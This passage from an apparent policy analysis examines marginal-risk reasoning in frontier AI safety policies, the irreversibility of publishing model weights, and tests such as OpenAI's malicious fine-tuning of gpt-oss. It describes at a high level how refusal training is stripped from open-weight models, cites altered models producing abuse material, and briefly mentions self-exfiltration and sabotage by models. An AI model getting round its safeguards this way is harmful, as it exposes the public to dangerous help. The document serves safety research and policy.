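| Amazon | February 2025 | Asks whether a model gives material help beyond public research and existing tools, which might include other models |
| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | May adjust security if publicly available models with weaker security have similar capabilities |

Meta's test is the most permissive if taken literally. A model reaches the "critical" threshold only if the threat scenario would not occur without that model. If two models could each enable the same attack, neither is critical, even though the attack is now possible. Williams and colleagues note that it is unclear how Meta applies the test in practice.

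Anthropic has moved furthest. Its first policy, in 2023, let it loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was heading for imminent global catastrophe, and only in consultation with governments. From October 2024, it could consider lowering its safeguards if another developer had passed, or was about to pass, a danger threshold without equivalent measures. The company rewrote the whole policy in February 2026.

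The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) in force since July separates what the company plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry, and Anthropic declines to commit to following the recommendations on its own. It argues that if one developer paused for safety while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. The earlier policy promised to reduce the absolute risk of Anthropic's models to an acceptable level whatever other developers did. Holden Karnofsky's *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), a personal post about the rewrite, notes that Anthropic had always warned it might revise key commitments if other developers did not adopt similar ones.

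Anthropic attached procedures to the looser rule. If it judges industry-wide risk to be high and goes ahead partly on marginal-risk grounds, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with its competitors', how the comparison affected the decision, and what it has done to encourage regulation. If marginal risk plays a major role, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve the risk report. Anthropic also promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against known chemical and biological weapons, whatever its rivals do.

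Some of Anthropic's commitments tighten when competitors do better. If it has strong evidence that all its frontier competitors can show they have contained catastrophic risk, it promises to match or exceed them, and to delay its own models until it can. It would also delay if it had a clear lead. Both commitments apply only to models that could automate AI research or dramatically speed it up, and Anthropic admits that it will often lack the information to tell whether they apply.

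The policy describes marginal-risk analysis as taking account of the risks "unavoidably posed by other AI systems". One company can reasonably treat the risks from other companies' systems as unavoidable, but if every company does so, most of the total risk can go uncounted, as in the earlier example of three developers.

Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches its "High" danger threshold until it has sufficiently minimized the risks. A clause added in April 2025 lets the company adjust its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous system without comparable ones. *Updating our Preparedness Framework* says OpenAI would first confirm that the situation had really changed, announce the adjustment publicly, judge that it did not meaningfully raise the risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards stricter than the rival's.

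That text may soon change. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported in August that a revision was under way. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra* still applied the framework and linked to the April 2025 announcement when it announced on 1 September that the new model had reached the company's highest danger level for hacking.

OpenAI and Anthropic both measure at least some capabilities against a fixed baseline. OpenAI asks how much a model helps novices make known biological or chemical weapons compared with the tools of 2021. For novel weapons, Anthropic's example of a baseline is a world with only the best models of 2023. A rival's release therefore doesn't make a model look less dangerous under these tests, but it does affect what the company thinks it must do about the danger, which is harder for outsiders to see than a threshold.

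### The exemption in the European code

The European Union has written the premise into its code of practice for general-purpose AI, which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety and security chapter applies only to the few companies with the most advanced models. The experts who led its drafting assumed there would be about five to fifteen such companies, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*.

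The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025) requires companies to protect their unpublished weights from theft and unauthorised access. It exempts a model that is less capable than at least one model anyone can download, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing something worse than what is available for free. The exemption is narrower than the companies' clauses in one respect, because an equally capable model doesn't qualify.

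The exemption still has gaps. It does not specify whether the model must be inferior in every respect, so a company might claim it for a model that is weaker overall but better at biology. Besides the protections against theft, it removes duties that cover sabotage by a model and attempts by a model to copy its own weights out of the company's systems. The availability of a better model for download does not affect either of those two dangers. And if one developer publishes the strongest open-weight model, every company with a weaker model is exempt from these duties.

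The code is much stricter about safeguards against misuse. Companies may do less testing and reporting on a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than a "safe reference model". The reference model must either have been on the market before the code was published in July 2025 or have passed a full risk assessment. The company must know enough about how the reference model works and have no reasonable grounds to think its risks unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant tests, apart from minor gains that add no material risk, and must raise no materially different threats. The company must justify the comparison in writing and allow a margin for uncertainty.

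A rival's carelessly released model should therefore not qualify as a reference. The rule also appears to prevent a chain of small steps from one model to the next, since a model that skipped parts of the full assessment can't serve as the next model's reference. Even with a valid reference, the company may go ahead only if it judges its own model's risks acceptable. Williams and colleagues nevertheless found the law ambiguous on whether companies may use competitors as a baseline for safety, as opposed to security.

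### How the least careful developer sets the standard

Suppose five companies each block 95% of attempts to get dangerous help from their models, and each has a policy that lets it weaken its safeguards to match a rival's. If one company cuts its safeguards and blocks only 50%, the other four can cite that to justify cutting theirs too. Williams and colleagues warn of this race to the bottom.

Suppose one of five AI companies cuts its model's safeguards and the other four then do the same. For criminals who know all five models and can switch freely, the first cut causes most of the harm and the later ones change little. But the later cuts also remove any protection those safeguards gave the four companies' ordinary users, and they help criminals who hadn't heard of the first model or couldn't easily use it. If the first company later restores its safeguards, the other four models may still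 have weak ones. If it published its weights, it can't restore the safeguards in copies that people have already downloaded.

The slow accumulation of risk described earlier can happen without any company defecting. A sudden fall in safety standards is easier to see and to trace to one company's decision, so the public or a government might react, although perhaps too late if competition is fierce. Slow accumulation is less likely to provoke a reaction until something goes wrong. To prevent a sudden fall, companies need a minimum standard that they keep whatever their rivals do. To control slow accumulation, someone must track the total risk and limit it.

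### What defenders can say for matching a rival

Companies have a serious argument for considering their rivals. Safeguards are expensive, and Constantin puts the computing overhead of OpenAI's new monitoring at about 20%. If attackers can use another company's model, that money may protect nobody. Google DeepMind argues in its 2025 policy that certain protections lose much of their value to society unless the whole industry adopts them. Williams and colleagues agree that scaling back in such a case seems reasonable at first glance. Anthropic adds that a careful company that falls behind can do less safety research.

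The argument is sound for misuse to the extent that the three conditions hold. It doesn't extend to accidents, because a company's safeguards protect its own customers whatever its rivals do. Courts may not accept it as a defence either. Williams and colleagues describe a worker who works at five asbestos mines, where the dust at any two is enough to cause a fatal cancer. Each mine's operator could argue that its failure to protect him made no difference, but courts in some jurisdictions would hold all of them liable. They offer this as an analogy, without a full legal analysis.

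Defenders can also cite GAMAB, the European transport rule whose French name means "globally at least as good", to show that a relative standard can be respectable. But GAMAB uses the state of the art as its standard, while the companies' clauses on lowering safeguards use a rival that has neglected safeguards. The European code is closer to GAMAB, because it requires a company to compare its model with a safe reference model, one whose risks the company has reason to consider acceptable.

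OpenAI's conditions address the danger of a race more directly. Public notice would let critics object, and a company that stays stricter than its rival can't set a new low. But staying stricter than a company that blocks 50% of attacks requires blocking only slightly more than 50%. Mistakes can also start a decline even if every company tries to follow the rule. If a company that blocks 95% of attacks wrongly believes that a rival blocking 90% blocks only 80%, it may cut its own rate to 85% and think it has kept the rule. The rival can then point to a competitor whose safeguards really are weaker.

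In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI researchers feared that other companies would use Anthropic's rewrite of its Responsible Scaling Policy as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. On balance, though, they thought it was better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. On this view, the old pledges gave less protection than they seemed to, because a company under enough pressure would have dropped them anyway.

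Companies could avoid the problem by agreeing on minimum safeguards, so that those accepting the agreement could not use one another as an excuse for weaker ones. Business Today's *OpenAI warns of autonomous AI risks, urges to set global rules* reported that OpenAI called in September 2026 for international standards with "agreed-upon baselines for the rigor of technical safeguards", covering both open and closed models. A developer outside the agreement could still publish a capable model with weak safeguards, and the others would again have to decide how much good their own safeguards would do.

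## Why the irreversibility of publishing weights matters to the assessment

A company that weakens the safeguards on a closed model can restore them the next day, and can withdraw the model if people use it to do serious harm. A developer that publishes the weights gives up both options. Two releases can therefore add the same risk on the day they come out but lead to very different amounts of harm over the following years. Critics of marginal-risk assessment argue that it measures how much risk a release adds but doesn't adequately account for how long that risk lasts.

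### What a developer can no longer do

Kapoor and colleagues list five properties that distinguish open models from closed ones, one of which is that developers cannot rescind access. Even if every hosting site deletes its copy, people who have already downloaded the weights can keep them and pass them on.

Meta's first LLaMA model leaked in March 2023, about a week after Meta began giving the weights to researchers it approved case by case. In *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models*, Seger, Dreksler and colleagues (2023) expect such leaks to be frequent, because a model's weights usually take up less than 256 gigabytes and people can share them without leaving a trace. The leak is good evidence that a developer can't count on keeping weights within a chosen group, but not much evidence about harm, since LLaMA was a weak model by today's standards.

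Corrections don't reach the copies either. When a company fixes a flaw in a closed model, every customer gets the fixed version at once. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people switch. Seger and colleagues note that even developers who build on ordinary open-source software usually fail to install its updates. Model users have less reason to update, because a software patch usually protects the person who installs it, while a safety update to a model often removes something the user could do before. Criminals will prefer the old version, and so may someone who makes nude art with an image generator.

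The developer can also no longer see how people use the model, though Kapoor and colleagues note a partial exception. Services that specialise in hosting open-weight models know which models their customers run, so a developer could arrange some monitoring with them.

A licence is a weak substitute for control. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) mentions reports that Chinese users had adapted Meta's open-weight models for military purposes, which the licence explicitly forbade.

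### Why a lasting decision needs more than one assessment

Seger and colleagues argue for withholding some models because of what happens after release. People will use a general-purpose model for tasks that nobody assessed, fine-tune it, and connect it to other software. Any flaw in the original passes into the products they build, and their changes can create new flaws or bring back ones the developer had fixed. The developer can watch for trouble and intervene if people work through its API, but would be "powerless to backtrack" on the harm if they have the weights. Seger and colleagues therefore want developers to consider such harms before release and look for safer ways to get the same benefits.

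They argue that some highly capable future models will be too risky to publish, "at least initially", but may become safe to publish later as society's defences improve. They accept that open release brought substantial net benefits up to 2023, and that the models of the time arguably did not pose the most extreme dangers.

An assessment before release is a forecast, and it may be wrong. The developer of a closed model can treat its assessment as provisional, because it can watch what happens and change its mind. A mistake then causes harm until somebody notices and acts. With published weights, the same mistake can cause harm until people stop using the model, which could be years later, so an error does more harm even if the forecast is equally accurate. A single assessment is therefore a better guide when the developer can reverse its decision.

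Regulators have responded by asking for more work before release. Özcan and colleagues report that the European code of practice recognises how hard it is to monitor open-weight models after release, and encourages their developers to concentrate on safeguards before publication, clear documentation, and warnings to those who build on the model. This is sensible, but it makes even more depend on the pre-release assessment, which the developer can't revisit. Özcan and colleagues also warn that, without earlier tracking and testing, people may find out that a model has crossed a dangerous threshold only after someone has misused it.

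### What the ability to withdraw a model is worth

An example with invented numbers shows what a developer gives up by publishing a model's weights. Suppose a new model has a 2% chance of proving harmful, in which case it will cause 200 units of harm a year. Nobody can tell in advance whether it is harmful, but six months of use will reveal this.

If the developer keeps the weights and offers the model as a service, it can withdraw access after six months. The expected loss is

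*0.02 × 200 × 0.5 = 2 units*

If it publishes the weights and people use them for five years, the expected loss is

*0.02 × 200 × 5 = 20 units*

Open release must then bring more than 18 units of extra benefit over the five years, or 3.6 a year, to be the better choice. An assessor who considered only the risk per year would have assigned 4 units to both releases and missed the difference.

The figure of 18 falls sharply if other models would have caused most of the harm. Suppose 90% of it would have happened anyway, because the same people would have used something else. The expected losses that count against the release are then 0.2 with withdrawal and 2 without, and the gap is 1.8. In general,

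*gap = (1 − s) × p × h × (T − t)*

where *s* is the share of the harm that would have happened anyway, *p* the chance that the model proves harmful, *h* the harm per year, *T* the number of years people use the published weights, and *t* the time until the developer withdraws a closed model. A developer with good evidence that a ready substitute exists can largely set irreversibility aside. If the model lets people do something new, *s* is close to zero and the full 18 applies.

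The value of *s* is partly a result of irreversibility. In the example, the first release adds 18 more units of risk than a closed one would, and a later release appears to add a tenth as much as the first because nobody can withdraw the first.

The gap also depends on how quickly the developer notices harm. If it takes three years to notice the harm from its closed model, the gap falls from 18 to 8, and if it never notices, there is no gap. Being able to withdraw a model reduces harm only if the developer watches for harm and is willing to give up a product that earns money.

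A developer can also keep the weights for now and publish them later, but it can't take them back once they are published. Economists call the value of keeping a choice open its option value, and here it is large. Suppose the developer offers the model as a service for six months and publishes the weights only if no harm appears. Publishing at once instead adds half a year of the extra benefits of openness, plus the other four and a half years of benefits in the 2% of cases in which the developer would have held the weights back. Those gains outweigh the 18 units only if openness brings more than about 30 units a year, compared with 3.6 when the alternative was never to publish.

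That calculation optimistically assumes that offering the model as a service for six months would reveal the harm. People can make changes to published weights that a company can forbid its customers to make, such as removing the safeguards, so a model that does no harm as a service may still do harm after publication.

### How risk can grow after the assessment

The example also assumes that the yearly harm stays the same, but a published model can become more dangerous even if its weights never change. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind and GovAI, describes three main kinds of "non-model gains", its term for improvements in what people can do with a model that don't come from advances in the model itself.

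**Inference gain** comes from giving a model more computing power while it answers, for example by letting it reason longer or make many attempts. This can help a small model match a larger one. Goemans and colleagues cite a technique that brought a small open-weight model, Qwen3-4B, level with OpenAI's larger o3-mini. They also report that the open-weight DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent tests by generating 1.5 to 2.5 times as much text.

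**Systems gain** comes from the software people build around a model, often called a scaffold, which can give the model tools and divide up its work. Google's Big Sleep combined a language model with a code browser and a debugger, and became the first agent of its kind to find a previously unknown security flaw. Other groups, some with few resources, have since built systems that help find flaws automatically. Once someone publishes a scaffold's design, anyone can copy it and use it with a model they downloaded long before.

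Asset gain comes from combining a model with something its developer lacked, such as classified data or specialised military equipment. Few people hold such assets, so asset gain matters mostly for governments. It is also the hardest to estimate, because outsiders can't test it.

A commenter on *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* (2025), a post on the forum LessWrong, applies the same reasoning to Llama 3 405B, which Meta released in July 2024. Seven months later, researchers published 1,000 worked examples of step-by-step reasoning. The commenter argues that anyone could then cheaply turn the old model into a reasoning model, which nobody could have done when it came out. The commenter concludes that assessors should judge open-weight models by the computing power used to train them and by how well they predict text, because tests of current abilities will miss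 what later techniques can bring out. This is one person's argument, not a measured result, but it identifies a real problem for an assessor who tests a model once, with the techniques available that month.

As computing gets cheaper, more people can run the same weights. *Beyond Release* (2025), a paper on access to AI systems, points out that many researchers may be unable to run a model that needs a lot of computing power, even though its weights are public. It adds that a simple user interface can let malicious people with few computer skills use a model. So a developer's judgment that few criminals could run its model may be correct today and wrong two years later. In 2023, Seger and colleagues already considered computing costs a weak barrier. They put the cost of running the largest Llama 2 model on rented chips at about $4 an hour, and noted that someone attacking critical infrastructure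 might need only a few answers from it.

Future models may also learn while people use them. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) describes today's practice as training a model, freezing its weights, testing it and then deploying it, so the tests apply to the frozen weights. Goemans and colleagues explain that most current models stay frozen because learning new tasks tends to make them worse at old ones. If researchers solve that problem, a model that passed its tests could drift into unsafe behaviour, or a malicious user could steer it there.

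Closed models gain from most of these developments too, and Goemans and colleagues are mainly concerned with the companies that run them. But a company can retest its closed model, tighten its filters or withdraw it. Goemans and colleagues suggest that assessors ask what someone with a given budget could get out of a model in a given time, instead of looking for the most it could ever do. An assessor of an open-weight model could ask the same question over a period of several years, though Goemans and colleagues doubt that any developer can foresee everything others will build. They also accept that performance may continue to depend mainly on advances in the models themselves, in which case tests before release would miss less.

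In the example, suppose the harm starts at 200 units a year and rises by 100 each year as tools improve. The expected loss over five years is then 40 units instead of 20, and the gap between open and closed release grows from 18 to 38. An assessor who measured the model perfectly on the day of release would still have reported 200 units a year. If better defences instead reduce the harm by 50 units each year until it reaches zero, the expected loss is 10 and the gap is 8.

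### When irreversibility weighs less

Supporters of the framework can point out that Kapoor and colleagues, who proposed it, describe open release as irreversible and say the six steps help show how much this matters for each threat. Of the two threats they analysed, it matters more for sexual images of real people, because they expect people to keep misusing the image models already in circulation even if future ones have robust safeguards. It matters less for software flaws, because an attacker's copy becomes less useful as defenders repair the flaws that the same model helps them find.

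The example supports this, since the gap is 38 when harm grows and 8 when defences catch up. But an assessor could mention irreversibility and complete all six steps without estimating how long people will use the model or how bad a mistake would be. People may also switch to a better model, so the calculation shouldn't assume that copies stay in use for as long as they exist. If everyone who would misuse the model switches after two years, the expected loss from publishing it falls from 20 units to 8, and the gap from 18 to 6. There is some sign that people do switch, since Özcan and colleagues found that half of the ten most downloaded text models on Hugging Face in July 2025 were advanced general-purpose models less than a year old.

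This reply works for one model, but some harm can go uncounted when assessors also use a moving baseline. Suppose the replacement is also an open-weight model and just as harmful. Its assessor finds no added risk, because the old model is still available. The old model's assessor counted only two years of harm, because the new one was going to replace it. Neither assessment then includes the 12 units of expected harm in the last three years. Seger and colleagues also note that a dangerous model can stay dangerous after better ones appear.

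Scott Alexander gives a related reason for calm on Astral Codex Ten. The best closed models have stayed about six months ahead of the best open-weight ones, so if the closed models are under control, there is time to warn people and prepare before comparable weights are public. He is talking about AI takeover, and finds human misuse more troubling. The lead works as a trial period, like the six months of hosting in the example, but dangers that appear only when people modify the weights or find new uses for them years later would not show up in that time.

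Another reply is that closed weights can leak or be stolen. The LLaMA leak shows that restricted access can fail within days, and a company cannot recall stolen weights either. If there were a one-in-four chance that the closed model leaked to everyone on its first day, the expected loss from the closed release would rise from 2 units to 6.5, and the gap with the open release would fall from 18 to 13.5. The risk of theft therefore weakens the case for withholding weights, but theft would have to be close to certain to remove that case. A thief who keeps the weights private also gives far fewer people access than a developer who publishes them.

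Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, uses a mathematical model of release policies to work out more fully who would get a comparable model anyway. A group can get a substitute by several routes, including theft, training a copy on a closed model's answers, buying access through intermediaries, and waiting for a foreign company to publish something similar. If a group obtains a substitute at a constant rate λ per year, the chance that it still has none after *t* years is e^(−λt). Release adds only that fraction of the model's usefulness to what the group would have had by then.

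Commey initially assumes that sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies, find substitutes at a rate of 0.95 a year, and scattered defenders with fewer resources at 0.70. On average, the adversaries wait about 1.05 years for a substitute and the defenders about 1.43. After one year, release adds 39% of the model's usefulness for the adversaries and 50% for the defenders, so restriction has held the defenders back more. Petty criminals who have no substitute get the full benefit of release.

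These rates can replace the 90% in the worked example. If sophisticated adversaries caused all the harm, they would have had a substitute during about 86% of the four and a half years, and the gap would fall from 18 to about 2.6. If petty criminals with no substitute caused it, the gap would stay at 18. So the reply is strong for state agencies and organised crime but weak for opportunists. Commey assumed these rates rather than measuring them, and each of the four release policies the paper compares is best under some of them.

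The remaining reply is that withholding weights also has irreversible effects. Companies regularly retire closed models, and Kapoor and colleagues note that scientists then can't repeat experiments that relied on them. A company that can withdraw a model from criminals can also withdraw it from everyone else. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, the company's staff first tried to analyse the attack with closed models. According to an account quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog, the providers' safeguards blocked their requests because they couldn't tell a defender from an attacker. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, an open-weight model that they ran on their own machines, where no provider could block their requests.

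Commey's model includes a one-off cost for irreversible losses. This cost is initially positive for open weights, because nobody can recall them, and zero for controlled access. But Commey also allows for lasting losses under controlled access, from a break-in at the provider, a failure that hits all its users at once, or a government that captures the provider for political ends.

The worked example does not refute this reply. It shows that an open release must bring more than 18 units of extra benefit, but it does not estimate those benefits and assumes that closed access does no lasting damage. Even a 1% chance that closed access causes a one-off loss of 1,800 units would cancel the 18-unit gap.

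## Safeguards that can be removed after release

Before releasing a model's weights, developers usually train it to refuse dangerous requests, and they often report how reliably it does so. Someone who wants help with a crime can download the weights and undo that training. An assessor who tests the model as released is therefore testing a version that the most dangerous users won't run. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (2025), OpenAI researchers Wallace, Watkins and colleagues call this the "one key flaw" of earlier assessments that relied on refusal rates.

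This objection accepts the idea of marginal risk but holds that assessors often calculate it for the wrong model, because users can remove safeguards after release. Some developers also publish filters alongside the weights to catch harmful questions and answers, but users who run the model on their own machines can leave the filters off.

### Why refusals come off easily

In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of documents, and picks up most of its knowledge, including chemistry and biology. A much shorter stage then shapes how it behaves, for example by teaching it to be polite and to decline certain requests. This later training rarely changes what the model can do. It typically adds a thin "wrapper" around the model's abilities, in the words of a 2023 paper by Jain and others that *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues,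 2025) quotes at its start. A model that declines to explain how a toxin works still holds the information, and removing its refusals takes far less training than teaching it the information would.

Yang and others showed in 2023 that further training could remove the refusals from models trained to be safe. Qi and others reported the same year that fine-tuning on harmless data could also weaken safeguards, so a company that adapts a model to its own documents may remove protections without meaning to. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*, a 2026 review by Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, reports that dozens of steps of hostile fine-tuning can undo even the best safety training. Each step is one small adjustment of the weights.

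By 2026, removing a model's safeguards no longer required a researcher. The Financial Times reported that it had removed the safeguards from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes without specialist hardware, and that the altered model answered questions the original had refused (reprinted in the Irish Times as *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes*, 2026). Most people who want such a model can simply download an altered copy that someone else has shared online. The creator of the software the newspaper used claims that people have made more than 3,500 altered models with it, and that these have been downloaded 13 million times. The download count doesn't measure how many people use the models or what they use them for.

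### Comparing worst with worst

If attackers modify models, an assessor should compare the worst version a capable attacker could make of the new model with the worst version the same attacker could make of models already available. Comparing them with only one of the models modified gives a misleading answer.

Suppose an assessor gives two models 100 test questions that stand in for the hard parts of a dangerous project. The scores here are invented.

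| Version of the model | Existing open-weight model | New model | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| As the developer released it | 4 | 1 | −3 |
| With refusals removed | 30 | 33 | +3 |
| With refusals removed and extra training in the subject | 36 | 41 | +5 |

The new model offers 5 points more than the old one to an attacker who can modify both, although it looks safer as released because it refuses more often. If the assessor modifies the new model fully but only removes the refusals from the old one, the difference is 41 − 30 = 11, more than twice the correct figure. If the assessor leaves the old model as released, the difference is 37.

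The right row depends on the attacker. A petty criminal can reach the second row by downloading an altered copy, but the third requires specialised data, skill and money. An assessor will know which row to use after identifying the attacker, which is the first of Kapoor and colleagues' six steps.

### OpenAI's test of gpt-oss

OpenAI did much of this before it published gpt-oss-120b and a smaller model in August 2025. Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such tests before release.

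Wallace and colleagues fine-tuned a near-final version of the larger model as an attacker might, a method they call malicious fine-tuning. They assumed an attacker with technical expertise, good training software, the ability to collect specialised data and a computing budget in the millions of dollars, who could not build a comparable model from scratch. They first trained the model to stop refusing unsafe requests, and its refusal rate fell to nearly zero while it kept its scores on general tests. They then trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, where it practised on 264 challenges from security competitions. OpenAI did not publish the modified models.

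The comparison models were OpenAI's closed model o3 and, in biology, three open-weight models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had judged o3 to be below the "High" danger level in its Preparedness Framework, so a model weaker than o3 should be below that level too.

The refusals of gpt-oss hid much of its ability to answer questions about biological threats. On a test of long written answers on the subject, the version OpenAI meant to publish scored zero because it refused to answer. After malicious fine-tuning, it beat the human experts' score of about 20%. An assessor who relied on the released version would have recorded no ability.

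The modified model scored one point higher than o3, and about the same as Kimi K2, on a biology test of tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that laboratory workers seldom write down. It did worse than o3 on the other in-house biology tests. It was slightly better than DeepSeek at finding errors in laboratory procedures, but worse than human experts. Its scores on long written answers were statistically indistinguishable from those of the three competing open-weight models, but it clearly beat them on TroubleshootingBench, a new set of questions based on procedures that biologists had used themselves and that were not online. SecureBio, a nonprofit that studies biological risks, helped run separate tests, on which the modified model scored about the same as o3 and three to five points above DeepSeek with a browser.

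The extra training hardly improved gpt-oss's hacking. No version of gpt-oss did better than o3, and every model scored zero on simulated computer networks unless it received hints. Most failures came from general weaknesses, such as managing time badly or giving up too soon, rather than ignorance of hacking. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts at each professional-level challenge to solve three-quarters of them. A well-funded attacker could make that many attempts when searching published code for flaws, but someone trying to break into a live system unnoticed probably could not.

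OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model did not reach the High level in either field. On most of the biology tests, at least one existing open-weight model already matched or nearly matched gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the release's marginal risk to be small, and OpenAI went ahead.

### How the verdict depends on the baseline

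The comparison with open-weight rivals resembles the one in the example that gave 11 points instead of 5. Wallace and colleagues got round the rivals' refusals where necessary, but did not give them the extra biology training or the tools that gpt-oss received. They acknowledge that they therefore underestimated how dangerous the rivals could become. Correcting this would probably make the added risk from gpt-oss look even smaller.

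The baseline also changed during the study. Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking came out after SecureBio had finished its analysis, so its comparison with open-weight models covers only DeepSeek. An assessor who had finished a few weeks earlier would have had weaker models for comparison and might have found a larger increase in risk from the same model.

The comparison with o3 may instead understate the marginal risk. For the biology tests, OpenAI used a version of o3 without refusals, which was not available to the public, to represent the most that an attacker could get by jailbreaking the public version. If jailbreaks recover only part of o3's ability, a modified gpt-oss could give some attackers more help than they could get from the public o3, even though it scores lower than the version without refusals.

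The comparison with o3 also depends on where OpenAI sets the threshold for High. METR (2025), a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reviewed the method and pointed out that o3 had already beaten the expert score on three of four biology tests. The exception was ProtocolQA, the test on errors in laboratory procedures, so a model's classification might depend heavily on that one test. An early version of ProtocolQA had overestimated the models, and OpenAI corrected it and retested them all. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but did not reveal them or explain its reasoning, so outsiders can't check how close the model came to High.

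METR's review is useful but narrow. OpenAI adopted nine of its 17 recommendations and at least partly addressed all six that METR considered urgent. But OpenAI considered only suggestions that it could carry out within 14 business days, and METR worked under a nondisclosure agreement that gave the company approval over the published text. METR did not assess whether OpenAI should release the model. It also did not examine attackers with more resources than the study assumed, or the possibility, which it mentions, that a biology start-up could retrain the model for legitimate purposes and publish a version that others then misuse.

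Wallace and colleagues list reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their training data were limited, their supporting software was simple, and further pretraining on the material OpenAI had filtered out might have given the model more knowledge. Most of their tests were harmless stand-ins for steps in an attack, and they didn't run an uplift trial with human participants. The study can't show how much more a novice could do with gpt-oss than with the tools of 2021, the comparison OpenAI uses to define High risk in biology.

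They also warn that a series of releases, each adding little risk, can ratchet up the total. They advise developers to consider absolute risk too, though their own company had just justified a release partly by its small marginal risk.

### Keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model

If refusals only hide a model's dangerous knowledge, a more durable safeguard would be to leave that knowledge out of its training. O'Brien and colleagues tested this by training several models from scratch, some on ordinary text and some on text with material related to biological threats removed. Each model had 6.9 billion parameters (weights), which is small by current standards, and was trained on 550 billion tokens (words and word fragments).

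The filter first searched every document for a list of terms. The strictest version discarded any document containing at least two of them, which removed between 8% and 9% of the collection. A milder version used a second, smaller model in the last phase of training to keep flagged documents that were harmless. Filtering added less than 1% to the computing required for training.

O'Brien and colleagues then tried to teach the filtered models the missing knowledge by fine-tuning them for up to 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text related to biological threats. This took about 17 hours on two powerful chips. The filtered models resisted more than ten times as much hostile training as models protected only by later safety training. Harmless fine-tuning, which quickly weakened the later safeguards, did not restore the missing knowledge. O'Brien and colleagues observed no loss of unrelated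 ability on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading comprehension, but they caution that removing so much text might have effects that standard tests don't detect.

OpenAI's results with gpt-oss were less encouraging. The company roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in pretraining, but gpt-oss did about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability trained without that reduction. A model that sees half of the relevant documents may still learn most of the facts in them, which would explain why the much stricter *Deep Ignorance* filter worked better. Casper and colleagues think success may depend on such details, but developers publish too little about their filtering to allow a precise comparison.

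Filtering has a limit even when it works, because a model that never learned a subject can still use a document that the user supplies. The filtered models answered well when O'Brien and colleagues gave them a passage containing the answer. A later safeguard called circuit-breaking, which scrambles a model's internal processing of harmful material, reduced this ability. But no combination of defences survived an attack that used both fine-tuning and supplied documents.

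O'Brien and colleagues reply, on marginal-risk grounds, that someone who can find the right document could read it without the model. This is a good reply if finding the document is the hard part, but a weaker one if the difficulty lies in knowing what to look for or in applying the information. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts search their own subject better than beginners do, and the same may be true of models, but they know of no direct test with large models.

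Filtering also seems unable to prevent behaviour that requires no special knowledge. Models trained without toxic text can still produce abuse, and can be easier to manipulate in some ways than models trained on it. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works on precise facts found in a small share of documents, but not on general tendencies such as rudeness or willingness to help with a crime. The Financial Times and the safety group Alice found that an altered version of Google's Gemma 3 wrote stories describing child sexual abuse, which takes little more than the ability to write.

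Determined attackers may still get past these safeguards. O'Brien and colleagues concede that 10,000 training steps is not very much in absolute terms, since someone able to run 100 steps can usually run thousands. They think getting good training material may be the harder part. The harmless dataset they used belongs to a collection of datasets and tests that cost over $200,000 to make, and dangerous material might be much harder to assemble. But they did not study how much such material an attacker would need, and they tested small models on multiple-choice questions, not on helping people in a laboratory.

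### Why cyber skills are harder to filter

Filtering has a fairly clear target in biology, because a model can lack knowledge of how to enhance a virus and still be useful for most other work. Hacking has no such boundary, because programmers learn to repair a flaw by learning how an attacker could exploit it, and both tasks rely on ordinary skill at reading and writing code. Casper and colleagues consider filtering out abilities so closely tied to beneficial ones an open question.

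The gpt-oss results suggest a further difficulty. If a model fails at hacking mainly because it manages its time badly and uses its tools clumsily, a developer who fixes those faults to make it a better office assistant will also make it better at hacking, even if hacking texts were filtered out of its training data. The developer could filter out much more, including most material on how software works, but the model would then be poor at programming and few people would want it.

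### What remains unsolved

Casper and colleagues describe 16 open technical problems, and resistance to tampering is central to several of them. Developers of new defences often report that their models withstand thousands of examples of hostile training. When other researchers attack the same defences, the best withstand only several hundred training steps. The methods that last longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency.

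It is also unclear how much resistance would be enough. Thousands of steps of fine-tuning may take minutes and cost tens of dollars, so an attack may still be cheap even if a defence makes it ten times as much work. Casper and colleagues conclude that an attacker can undo any model's safeguards with enough training on enough data, and that developers can only hope to make this sufficiently laborious. They also ask whether large models might infer dangerous facts from harmless documents, in which case filters would have to remove more and more training data as models improve.

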